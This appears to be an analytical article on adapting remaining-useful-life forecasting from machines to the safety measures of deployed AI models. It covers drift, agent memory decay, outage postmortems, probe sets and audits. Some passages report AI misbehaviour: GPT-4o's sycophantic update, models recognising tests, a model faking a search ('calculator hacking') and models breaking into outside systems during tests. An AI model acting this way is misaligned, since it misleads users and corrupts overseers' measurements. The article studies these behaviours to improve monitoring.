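# Forecasting when a deployed AI model will breach its safety thresholds with remaining-useful-life methods

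## What remaining-useful-life prediction does, and what it would mean for an AI model

Prognostics is the engineering discipline that predicts when a machine or component will stop doing its job. It mainly estimates remaining useful life (RUL), the time or amount of use left before the system first fails to meet its required performance. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes applications in commercial vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms. Maintenance crews there have traditionally either repaired a machine after it broke, causing downtime and secondary damage, or replaced parts on a fixed schedule, which discards parts that are still usable. A good RUL estimate lets them replace a part shortly before it would have failed.

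An AI model in service can also stop meeting a requirement. A company might require its customer-service chatbot to refuse at least 97% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and some months after launch the rate might fall below that. Weekly tests would reveal the shortfall only after it happened, whereas a forecast would leave time to prepare. It is not yet clear whether the methods that predict bearing failures can provide such a forecast, and few studies have tried the full method on a safety measure of an AI model. The methods were developed for machines and are easiest to follow there.

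### From vibration to a failure date

Engineers can seldom observe wear directly. They compute a health indicator, a number derived from measurements that stands for how far the system has degraded, and they fix a threshold at which the system counts as failed. Let T be the first time the indicator reaches the threshold. Then at any earlier time t,

RUL(t) = T − t.

Statisticians call T a first-passage time, the time at which a randomly varying quantity first reaches a given level. A system that crosses its limit on day 40 and recovers on day 41 therefore still failed on day 40. *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management* (Sankararaman and Goebel) gives the same definition for an indicator that falls as health declines, r = inf{n : x(n) < l}, which is the smallest number of steps n after which the state x is below the limit l. Nobody knows T in advance, so a proper forecast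 is a distribution of possible failure times.

A bearing from a commercial 2-megawatt wind turbine illustrates the whole process. A sensor recorded its vibration for six seconds a day over 50 days, at 97,656 samples a second, and an inspection after the last day found a crack in the bearing's inner ring. Abid, Sayed-Mouchaweh and Cornez used this record in *Adaptive Data-driven Approach for Fault Prognostics based on Normal Conditions* to test a method that doesn't need data from earlier failures.

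They first reduced each day's half-million readings to sixteen summary statistics, such as the spread of the signal and how spiky it was. A detector trained on the first ten days, which they treated as healthy, flagged degradation on day 11, the earliest day it could have done so because it was the first outside the training data. From then on, the method ranked the sixteen statistics every day by how consistently each moved in one direction and how closely it tracked time, and used the top-ranked statistic as the health indicator. The top-ranked statistic changed several times up to day 22. From day 23 it was always the average of a quantity that picks up sharp shocks at particular frequencies.

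The next step is to extrapolate the indicator to the threshold. Abid and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the indicator, scaled so that the threshold equalled 1, and solved for the day on which the curve would reach it. In an invented example, an indicator that stands at 0.30 today and grows at a continuous rate of 6% a day reaches 1 after ln(1/0.30)/0.06, or about 20 days. But the growth rate is an estimate. At 8% the answer is about 15 days, and at 4% it is about 30. An error of two percentage points therefore moves the predicted date five days earlier or ten days later, which is why the distribution of failure times is usually lopsided. Sankararaman and Goebel show that the RUL does not follow a bell curve even in a simple linear model whose single unknown does, and they call it an error to assume one for convenience.

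Each new measurement then revises the forecast. MathWorks' *Wind Turbine High-Speed Bearing Prognosis*, a worked example from the company's engineering software, combines several statistics from the same bearing into one health indicator and recomputes the whole distribution every day. Baru and Johnson's *Three Ways to Estimate Remaining Useful Life for Predictive Maintenance* shows one point in such a run, where the model predicts that the indicator will cross the threshold in about 9.5 days, with a confidence band around that estimate.

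Abid and colleagues' forecasts were far from the true remaining life until about half the degradation period had passed, and their error over the whole period averaged 43% of the true remaining life. Both they and MathWorks also set the threshold at the indicator's level on the final day, which an operator would learn only once the bearing had failed. I think this case is useful for showing how the method works, but it gives little evidence that the method can predict failures in advance.

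The last step is to act on the prediction. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, complain that research has concentrated on reducing prediction errors, although the purpose of a prediction is to support a decision. For a wind turbine, that decision depends on spare parts, transport, staff and, as Pashami and colleagues add, a weather forecast good enough to send people up the tower. Even an accurate warning is of little use if it comes too late to arrange all this.

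### What each kind of method needs

The bearing forecast used a trend and a threshold, but that method doesn't suit all records. MathWorks' *RUL Estimation Using RUL Estimator Models* groups remaining-useful-life methods into three families by the data they need.

Survival models need only failure times. Sankararaman and Goebel give an example with ten lifetimes: 85, 92, 93, 97, 98, 100, 101, 105, 110 and 120 units of time. The average is 100.1, but the expected remaining life of a unit that has reached 95 is more than 5.1, because the average includes three units that failed before then. The other seven lasted an average of 9.4 units of time beyond 95.

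The hazard rate is the chance that something still working will fail in the next unit of time or use. Three of the seven units still working at time 95 had failed by time 100. That is a hazard of roughly 9% per unit of time, compared with about 1% between times 80 and 90.

A right-censored record ends before failure, so it gives only a lower limit on the lifetime. For example, a unit still running at time 95 when the test stops has a lifetime of at least 95. Survival models can use such records, and leaving them out would make lifetimes look shorter than they are.

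Survival models do not need a health indicator, so a basic one gives the same forecast for every unit of the same age, whatever its condition. Some also use background facts about each unit, such as its supplier, manufacturing batch or operating regime.

Similarity models need much more data, in the form of run-to-failure records, each the full history of measurements on one unit from first use to failure. The model finds the past units whose histories most resemble the present one, takes the median of their lifespans and subtracts the present unit's age. If the closest matches lasted 160, 170 and 210 cycles and the present unit is at cycle 100, the forecast is 70 cycles. In *A Novel Similarity-based Method for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Jia, Cai and colleagues count this method among the favoured options where such records are abundant, because it is simple and accurate enough. It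 also requires that units degrade in similar ways, because otherwise the resemblance would not help predict when the present unit will fail.

Degradation models don't need recorded failures if the indicator has a clear trend and engineers know the threshold. Baru and Johnson point out that this is common in industry, where cautious maintenance means that machines rarely fail, but engineers still know, for example, that the liquid in a pump must stay below 160 °F. Past histories help set the model's starting assumptions, and the model then makes its forecast by extending the current unit's own curve.

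### What a good supply of failures looks like

The best-known collection of run-to-failure records in the field is simulated. It comes from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA simulator of a large turbofan engine, and researchers use it to compare forecasting methods. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) lists four subsets with 100, 260, 100 and 248 training engines. Each training engine starts with a different, unknown amount of wear, runs normally at first, then develops a fault and keeps running until it fails. The data include three operating settings and 21 noisy sensor readings for every operating cycle. Two subsets simulate a single operating condition, and the other two simulate six. The test engines' records are right-censored, meaning they stop some time before failure, and NASA supplies the true remaining lives separately so that researchers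 can score their forecasts.

*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) describes how the C-MAPSS engines fail. Each engine's losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially from a random starting point, at a random rate below a fixed ceiling. The engine fails when its health index, the smallest of several operating margins, reaches zero. The simulation's designers therefore gave every C-MAPSS engine a trend that leads to its failure.

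Researchers use simulated engines because real-world data often show faults at various stages but seldom follow one all the way to failure, according to Ramasso and Saxena's *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*. Collecting such histories is slow and expensive, many machines in service lack the right instruments, and owners keep data to themselves. Of the 40 publications the review covered, 22 used the first and easiest subset of the simulated data, with one fault type and one operating condition. Only three used the fourth, with two fault types and six conditions. The harder subsets are closer to what most operators face, because changing conditions mask the effects of a fault.

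### The same problem for a deployed model

An AI model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, usually stay the same after release no matter how many queries it answers, so the model does not wear with use as a bearing does. Any decline therefore has to come from the inputs, the accumulated context, the surrounding software, or an update that replaces the weights.

Failure also means something different for an AI model. A cracked bearing eventually stops working regardless of anyone's judgment, but a model fails, in the sense used here, when a safety measure, such as its refusal rate on harmful requests, crosses a threshold that people have chosen. The breach is the first time the true value of the measure crosses that threshold. Operators can only estimate the true value, for instance by running a probe set (a fixed set of test inputs) at regular intervals.

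Suppose the chatbot with the 97% requirement now has a refusal rate of 98.2%, and the rate has been falling by 0.1 percentage points a week. If it keeps falling at that pace, it will reach the threshold in 12 weeks. If the company relaxes the requirement to 96%, the forecast becomes 22 weeks, even though the model hasn't changed. The forecast therefore depends on a policy decision, which is mostly not true of a forecast for a bearing. But the company can set its threshold on the first day, without having to observe a failure first.

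According to MathWorks' *Models for Predicting Remaining Useful Life*, a machine's life can be measured in miles, gallons of fuel, repetition cycles or days. An AI model's life could be measured in days, queries, conversation turns or agent sessions, where an agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools. The choice of unit determines what counts as one "machine". If the unit is days, the machine is a particular model in a particular deployment, and a developer may have only a handful of those to learn from. If the unit is turns, each conversation is a separate machine that starts fresh and may be over in minutes. A busy service produces thousands of these a day, most of them right-censored because the user leaves before anything goes wrong.

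A forecast's probability means something different for a single unit than for a population. Sankararaman and Goebel distinguish testing many similar specimens from monitoring one unit in service. In the tests, the spread of lifetimes is real variation between units. The unit in service has a definite state, and the probabilities express only what the analyst knows about it. "One conversation in twenty goes wrong by turn 30" describes a population, while "This model has a 5% chance of a breach by March" is a judgement about a single case, which nobody can check by counting other cases unless those cases are comparable.

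### Four conditions for the transfer

Remaining-useful-life methods would need a deployed AI model to have a measurable state, a lasting trend, comparable past failures and a predictable pattern of use, though some methods don't need all four.

A state is measurable if a practical test tracks the safety property closely enough to show the model's current condition. Degradation and similarity models both start from that measurement, so any error in it carries into the forecast.

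The trend has to last from the forecast to the breach. Abid and colleagues rewarded indicators that moved in one direction because they explicitly assumed that the system cannot heal itself, which is reasonable for a cracked ring. Survival models can work without a visible trend, but they depend more on comparable past failures, meaning other models or conversations that broke down in the same way under similar use. Pashami and colleagues warn that industrial RUL methods often assume that future data will come from the same population as the training data, an assumption that may not hold for complex machines that do many different things.

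The usage profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that a system meets in service, and every method requires an assumption about it. Sankararaman and Goebel rank the unknown future as the most important source of uncertainty in prognostics. Their example is an electric vehicle, whose remaining range depends on terrain, weather and the driver's speed as well as on the battery. Analysts usually base their assumptions about future use on past experience. For a chatbot that answers billing questions, this would mean assuming that people will keep asking about bills.

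## How the safety performance of deployed models changes over time

An AI model's weights do not wear out, so hardware is the obvious place to look for degradation in an AI system. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian et al., 2021) sorts reliability data into failure times, degradation measurements and recurrent events, which are failures that can happen repeatedly in the same system. In AI, according to the paper, failure times and degradation measurements come mainly from hardware, such as graphics processors, while software mainly produces recurrent events. On that view, an AI model has a list of incidents but no degradation curve, so methods that extrapolate a curve have little data to use.

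The same paper concedes that a deployed model's performance can deteriorate when conditions change. Researchers have since documented gradual decline in ordinary prediction models and in agents with memory. The public record for language models consists mostly of abrupt faults. The best record of steady improvement comes from self-driving cars. Very little of this evidence measures safety directly.

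### Decline as the world moves on

A prediction model can get worse because the world changes and no longer matches the data it learned from. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how common this is. They collected 32 datasets with several years of dated records: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they trained four standard types of model to predict a number (a regression task): ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

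For each of the 128 pairings of dataset and model type, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each began on a random date with a model trained on the preceding year. The researchers then tested that model once, on data from a randomly chosen number of days later, and computed

relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at deployment).

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was on its first day, and a relative error of 2 means its mean squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues used only models that predicted well at the start and left out datasets in which the target quantity jumped abruptly.

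Performance declined with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairings, but in different ways. Sometimes the error grew no faster than linearly. Sometimes it stayed near its starting level for a long time and then rose sharply. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year before it broke down, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. In other pairings, the median error remained fairly low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. Some errors also rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even when the model was predicting less than an hour ahead.

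A fixed model has the same expected error for as long as its data come from the same distribution, so something in the data must have changed to cause these failures, even if a plot of the target shows nothing unusual. Vela and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that drift in the data cannot explain the failures and that unstable models are the cause. Their comparison does show that a change harmless to one model can badly degrade another. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model will decline as its predecessor did, even in the same job.

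They also plotted the chance, at each age, that a model's squared error is below twice its starting value. Each simulated deployment supplies only one reading, so the plot, unlike the survival curve it resembles, also counts models that crossed the limit earlier and then recovered. If models' error doubled every winter and returned to normal every spring, a summer reading would put nearly all of them within the limit, although by the first-passage definition they failed in their first winter.

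These models were small and had no safety task. The closest safety equivalent might be a filter for harmful requests that was trained on last year's requests and is now applied to this year's. A fixed probe set would miss a decline in the filter's performance on current requests, because neither the filter nor the probes would have changed.

### Decline as an agent's memory fills

An agent that works for the same person over many weeks usually keeps some record of earlier sessions, so the text it reads before answering keeps changing. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure how these changes affect reliability. They did over 400 runs, each with 50 to 200 simulated sessions, using ten memory systems and six models from the GPT and Claude families. The six scenarios included a research assistant, a personal planner and a software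 developer's assistant.

The main runs lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens (words and word fragments). A program planted facts in the conversations, changed some later, and added similar facts that the agent might confuse with them, such as another person's value for the same attribute. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answered questions about these facts, and a fixed rule compared its answers with an answer key. Because the program had planted the facts, the researchers could check whether the memory still held the right answer when the agent answered incorrectly.

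They distinguish four mechanisms of decline. Two of them, compression and interference, accumulate as the agent works. In compression, the memory system drops details when it writes or rewrites its notes. In interference, the right fact is still stored, but similar entries keep the agent from retrieving it.

Revision and maintenance failures follow particular events. A revision failure occurs when a fact changes and the agent gives an old version. A maintenance failure occurs when an operation on the system, such as replacing the model that writes the notes, removes knowledge the agent already had. To measure maintenance failures, the researchers replaced the note-writing model at session 30 and compared the result with a paired run that kept the original model.

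These are the results for five of the ten systems, with GPT-4o mini as the original model:

| Memory system | Compression: facts missing at session 50 | Interference: accuracy lost on facts still stored, sessions 8 to 50 | Revision: changed facts answered with a wrong version | Maintenance: extra facts lost after the model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw history) | 0% | 37 points | 57% | 0 points |
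| MemoryOS (stores and retrieves memory units) | 0% | 35 points | 87% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem (stores and retrieves memory units) | 8% | 29 points | 43% | 0 points |
| Summarize (rewrites a summary) | 88% | 15 points | 56% | −3 points |
| Consolidating (rewrites and merges notes) | 88% | 16 points | 19% | 7 points |

The decline in naive RAG most resembles wear. Its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points over 42 sessions, an average of about 0.9 points a session, even though it kept every word of the history and the facts in this part of the test never changed. This happened because similar entries accumulated. The loss was the same with GPT-6 Luna, because a stronger model still can't use passages that the search doesn't return. A stronger model helped far more in a system that lets the model write and manage its own notes, where the share of missing facts fell from 76% with GPT-4o mini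 to 9% with GPT-6 Luna.

The compression figures are harder to read as a trend because they count both facts the system never wrote down and facts it lost later. Zhu and colleagues found that systems which extract facts from conversations lose most of them when writing them down. Systems that repeatedly rewrite their notes within a word limit continue to lose facts as the history grows.

The model swap had very uneven effects. In the Consolidating system, the agent lost a further 64 percentage points of the stored facts when Claude Haiku 4.5 was replaced as the writer. Where GPT-4o mini had managed its own notes, a swap left the agent with 21 points more than in the paired run. The two runs in each pair had the same history and the same writer up to session 30, so extrapolating the earlier scores could not have predicted the difference.

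Users would have trouble noticing the decline. As memories accumulated, the Naive RAG agent seldom said it didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value, although the test's instruction to reply with only a value may have encouraged this. Accuracy was even lower when the agent had to use a fact in a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than when it was asked for the fact directly.

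AgingBench measures memory, so any conclusion about safety is a guess, though a reasonable one. If an agent's instruction never to contact a certain client is stored in the same notes as everything else, compressing those notes could remove it. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether agents break such instructions. Their program also controlled how many confusing facts each agent met, so the loss per session does not estimate the loss in real use.

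Even so, the results are evidence against the 2021 view that degradation data in AI come mainly from hardware. The weights were frozen and the hardware played no part, yet performance still declined with use. That view fits better for a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, although even such a chatbot may get worse during a single long conversation.

### Faults that arrive all at once

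A step change is an abrupt change in performance caused by a single event, with no preceding trend. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 went through one in August 2025. According to the company's notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quality fell for some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. The cause was a rollout of Anthropic's inference stack, the software that runs a trained model and produces its answers.

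Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes a wrong setting on some servers, unrelated to the model's weights, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

A weekly test at a random time would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within those 56.5 hours. If the fault had also pushed a safety measure past its threshold, that would have been a breach even if every weekly result looked normal. In its account, Anthropic does not report whether refusals or any other safety measure changed.

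Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user who reached the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent back there, so some people had much worse service than average.

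Suppose the chatbot that must refuse at least 97% of harmful test requests normally refuses 98.2%, but only 88.2% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate is 98.12%, a drop that most probe sets would be too small to detect. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 96.6%, which breaches the threshold. The rate would have been flat for more than three weeks before the traffic change, so a trend line fitted on 28 August would not have predicted the breach.

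The remaining fault had been in the software since at least the previous year. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. They removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, which exposed a deeper error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Measurements of the model's output before the removal would not have revealed the error, because the workaround masked it.

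Anthropic had run evaluations throughout, but they didn't show the decline that users were reporting. The company said this was because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

A step change can also come from an update to the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health. This case is closer to a safety breach than the Claude faults, which Anthropic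 described as quality problems.

### When several steps look like a slope

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
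- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Developers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the cause was in the product built around the models.

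In an invented example, the changes of 4 March and 26 March each take half a percentage point off a safety score that starts at 98.2%, leaving it at 97.2% by 27 March. A forecaster who assumes a steady decline of half a point every 22 days would expect the score to reach 97% on 4 April. Instead, it stays at 97.2% until 7 April, rises when the company reverses the first change, and is back at 98.2% on 10 April. The forecast fails because the score fell in two separate steps, with no gradual wear between them.

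Better tests might have found the steps sooner. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, that the memory bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the evaluations were too narrow to catch the effect of the new instruction. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of the agent's session files, containing 234,760 uses of software tools. She found that the agent more often edited code straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, though the symptoms closely match.

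### Improvement in self-driving cars

Performance can also improve after deployment. Engineers have long modelled this in ordinary software as reliability growth, a fall in the failure rate as people find and fix faults. The best public example in AI comes from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the test driver needs to take over for safety. The companies also report the miles each car drives, so researchers can calculate disengagements per mile.

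Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, examined 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the same events again with a simpler model, in which

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × exp(α + βt).

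Here t is the month, α sets the starting rate for each company, and β is the trend. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The two analyses agree except on Waymo:

| Company | Events | Miles driven | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate, 2026 analysis | Trend in the 2021 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | −2.1%, no clear trend | Falling |
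| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | Falling |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.19 million | 0.225 | −13.6% | Falling |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.10 million | 0.593 | +0.8%, no clear trend | Constant |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest event rate, so a count of failures means little without a measure of use. At Cruise's pace of improvement, the event rate would fall by about 58% in a year.

The disagreement over Waymo depends on how much random variation to expect. The basic version of the model assumes the variance of the monthly counts equals their average. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their average, so Pan and colleagues increased the standard error of the trend from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated trend, −0.021, is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Hong and colleagues' vehicle-level analysis fitted curves to the dates of individual events and estimated that Waymo's rate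 fell from near 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles. Pan and colleagues' later result is more cautious and seems safer to rely on. If 224 events over 2.7 million miles are too few to establish the direction of a trend, the few incidents that most AI developers record are unlikely to be enough.

In the 2021 analysis, Pony AI's rate fell from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1. The fall may be real, but its size depends heavily on two cars that drove very little and had all the disengagements in the first 200 days.

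Disengagements are an imperfect measure of safety too. A careful driver takes over more often, and dangerous behaviour goes uncounted if nobody intervenes. The disengagement rate might also fall because a company moved its tests to easier roads, a change the data don't record.

Another problem with projecting reliability growth is that traditional software reliability models assume testing and repair will eventually remove every fault. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because some errors may be intrinsic to the algorithm. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant rate of permanent failures to a falling rate of repairable ones.

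Suppose a system starts with 0.20 failures per thousand miles, of which 0.05 are permanent, and repairs halve the remaining 0.15 every six months. After six months the total is 0.125, a drop of 37.5%. If a forecaster expects the same percentage drop every six months, the forecast for the end of the second year is about 0.03. The true rate will be about 0.06, about twice the forecast. A company with a safety threshold of 0.04 would never meet it, because the rate cannot fall below the permanent 0.05.

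No comparable public record exists for language-model agents. Pan and colleagues call for logs that link each failure to the amount of use, in task-hours or tool calls, and to the software versions involved. Anthropic's two post-mortems describe six faults, but a failure rate can't be calculated from them because they don't list every fault or give the total amount of use.

### Which changes leave a trend to extrapolate

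Memory that fills up with use is the most likely source of a trend that lasts until the breach, since every session adds material and an operator can count the entries. The decline still may not be linear. In AgingBench's longer tests, Naive RAG's accuracy on changed facts fell once a fact had more versions than a single search could return. A forecaster who knew that limit could have anticipated the drop better than one who only extrapolated from the earlier scores.

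As prediction models age, their performance sometimes follows a trend that can be used for forecasting, but the neural network that broke down after a year shows that a long period of stable performance is weak evidence of safety. Reliability growth also produces a trend, as long as developers keep finding faults they can fix. That trend can help predict when a system will become good enough, which is a different question from when a good system will fail.

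Step changes provide no trend to extrapolate, but their dates are often known. The routing error became serious after a traffic change, and GPT-4o's sycophancy began with an update. An operator can mark every such change on the chart of a safety measure and look for a trend only between them. If the measure doesn't decline between changes, as it wouldn't in the Claude Code example, there was no trend, and the operator needs to forecast how likely the next change is to cause a breach.

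## Choosing a health indicator and a safety threshold

An operator who wants to look for a trend between updates first has to decide what to measure and what value counts as failure. *Health Indicator Forecasting for Improving Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Wang, Farahat and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to obtain a machine's health indicator. Engineers define it from what they know about the equipment, as with a chiller's cooling capacity, or an algorithm learns it from the records of past units. Learning an indicator takes many run-to-failure records, which hardly any AI developer has, so people will usually have to define the indicator for a deployed model themselves.

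### Three properties of a good indicator

Prognostics researchers often judge an indicator by its monotonicity, trendability and prognosability.

A monotonic indicator moves in one direction as the system degrades. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (2025), a study of bearings, smooths a record of K readings and then computes

monotonicity = |number of rises − number of falls| / (K − 1).

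*Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), a paper on industrial robots, instead uses a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the readings by size matches their order in time. The choice matters when data are noisy. Suppose a chatbot complies with 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.4, 1.3, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.8% of harmful requests in eight weekly tests. Without smoothing, the first formula gives |4 − 3| / 7, or 0.14, which makes the indicator look useless, while the rank correlation is 0.93.

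*Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) points out that noise and changing conditions make a perfect score unrealistic even for machines, which do not repair themselves. Developers do repair deployed models, so a model's score should cover only the periods between changes to the model.

Trendability means that the indicator follows a similar path in different units. Similarity models depend on this property, but the prediction models that Vela and colleagues tested often lacked it. In the bearing study, the word refers instead to the indicator's correlation with time in a single unit.

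Prognosability means the indicator ends at about the same value whenever a unit fails. If three bearings fail at vibration levels of 9, 10 and 11, a threshold of 9 catches all of them and wastes little of their useful life. If they fail at 4, 10 and 16, a threshold low enough to catch the first would mean retiring the third far too early.

A violation rate, the share of test requests on which a model breaks its policy, is automatically prognosable because the safety threshold fixes its value at failure. For example, a chatbot that must refuse 97% of harmful requests fails at a violation rate of 3%. Prognosability becomes a concern when the operator tracks a substitute, such as a statistic of the model's internal states, and needs to know its value when the violation rate reaches 3%.

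Assessing a health indicator's trendability or prognosability takes data from many failed units. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields* relied mainly on monotonicity because it judged the five bearings per operating condition in its dataset too few to assess the other two properties. A developer with five comparable deployments would have the same problem.

### The violation rate on a probe set

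The most direct indicator is the violation rate on a probe set. If the probes are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true violation rate and n is the number of probes. At a true rate of 1%, it is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 probes and 0.10 with 10,000. About 95% of samples would therefore give a measured rate between 0.4% and 1.6% with the smaller set, and between 0.8% and 1.2% with the larger one. Ten times as many probes reduce the error only by a factor of about three.

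Reusing the same probes every week makes this error a roughly constant bias. If the 1,000 probes happen to be slightly easy, the measured rate will be too low by a similar amount each week. That bias largely cancels when the operator compares one week with another, so a fixed set is good for tracking change, but it remains when the operator estimates how far the model is from the 3% limit.

Some weekly variation remains, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 answered 25.5% of the questions in a radiology exam differently when researchers repeated the exam several months later. Such changes may come from chance or from a model update.

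A probe set also becomes outdated as users move on to new topics and people who want to misuse the model find new phrasings. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count the bad replies. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when the conversations came from recent ChatGPT traffic, and by a factor of 2.44 when they came from WildChat, an older public collection from 2023 and 2024.

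A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

This result shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it acts on the difference. However, in one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, against 0.018% in real use. If recognizing tests lowered the measured violation rate by the same amount every week, the trend would not change. An update that makes the model better at spotting tests is a more serious problem, because the measured rate could then fall while the real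 rate rose.

### Audits of real traffic

Sampling real conversations avoids stale prompts and most of the signs that a model could use to recognize a test. But each audit uses new conversations, so each result has the full sampling error. Suppose a chatbot has a true violation rate of 1% and a limit of 1.5%, and reviewers check 1,000 harmful requests from its traffic every week. About one audit in 20 will put the rate above the limit by chance, or two to three false breaches a year.

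Noise also makes a real trend take longer to detect. The chatbot's refusal rate, for example, is 98.2% and falls by 0.1 points a week, so it will reach 97% in 12 weeks. With 1,000 requests a week, it takes ten audits for the estimated slope to be about two standard errors from zero, which leaves only three weeks. With 10,000 requests a week, it takes five audits, which leaves eight weeks.

Estimating the rate of a rare violation requires a far larger sample. Williams and colleagues tracked several behaviours, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. A sample of 10,000 would contain three or four cases, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 284,000 replies.

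Nobody can read that many replies, so developers use automated graders. The graders' mistakes matter more as violations get rarer. Suppose 35 in 100,000 replies are violations, and the grader catches all of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless replies. It then flags about 135 replies. If the true number of violations doubles to 70, the number flagged rises to about 170, or only 26%.

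Rates in real traffic also change for reasons unrelated to the model's condition. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI had changed system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) and other settings during this period. Users' requests may have changed too. A rate that fluctuates this much would score poorly on monotonicity.

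Another limit is that the study left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. A decline confined to these users or conversations would not show up.

Audits can also miss the failures they are meant to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January 2026 and which the company found in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, found no others of similar severity. In a survival analysis, a discovery like this would change a system's record from still working to having failed seven months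 earlier.

### Estimating errors without labels

Checking whether a model's answer was right requires a label, the correct answer as determined by a reviewer or by later events. Labels are expensive and often arrive late, so researchers have tried to estimate the model's error rate from its inputs and outputs alone.

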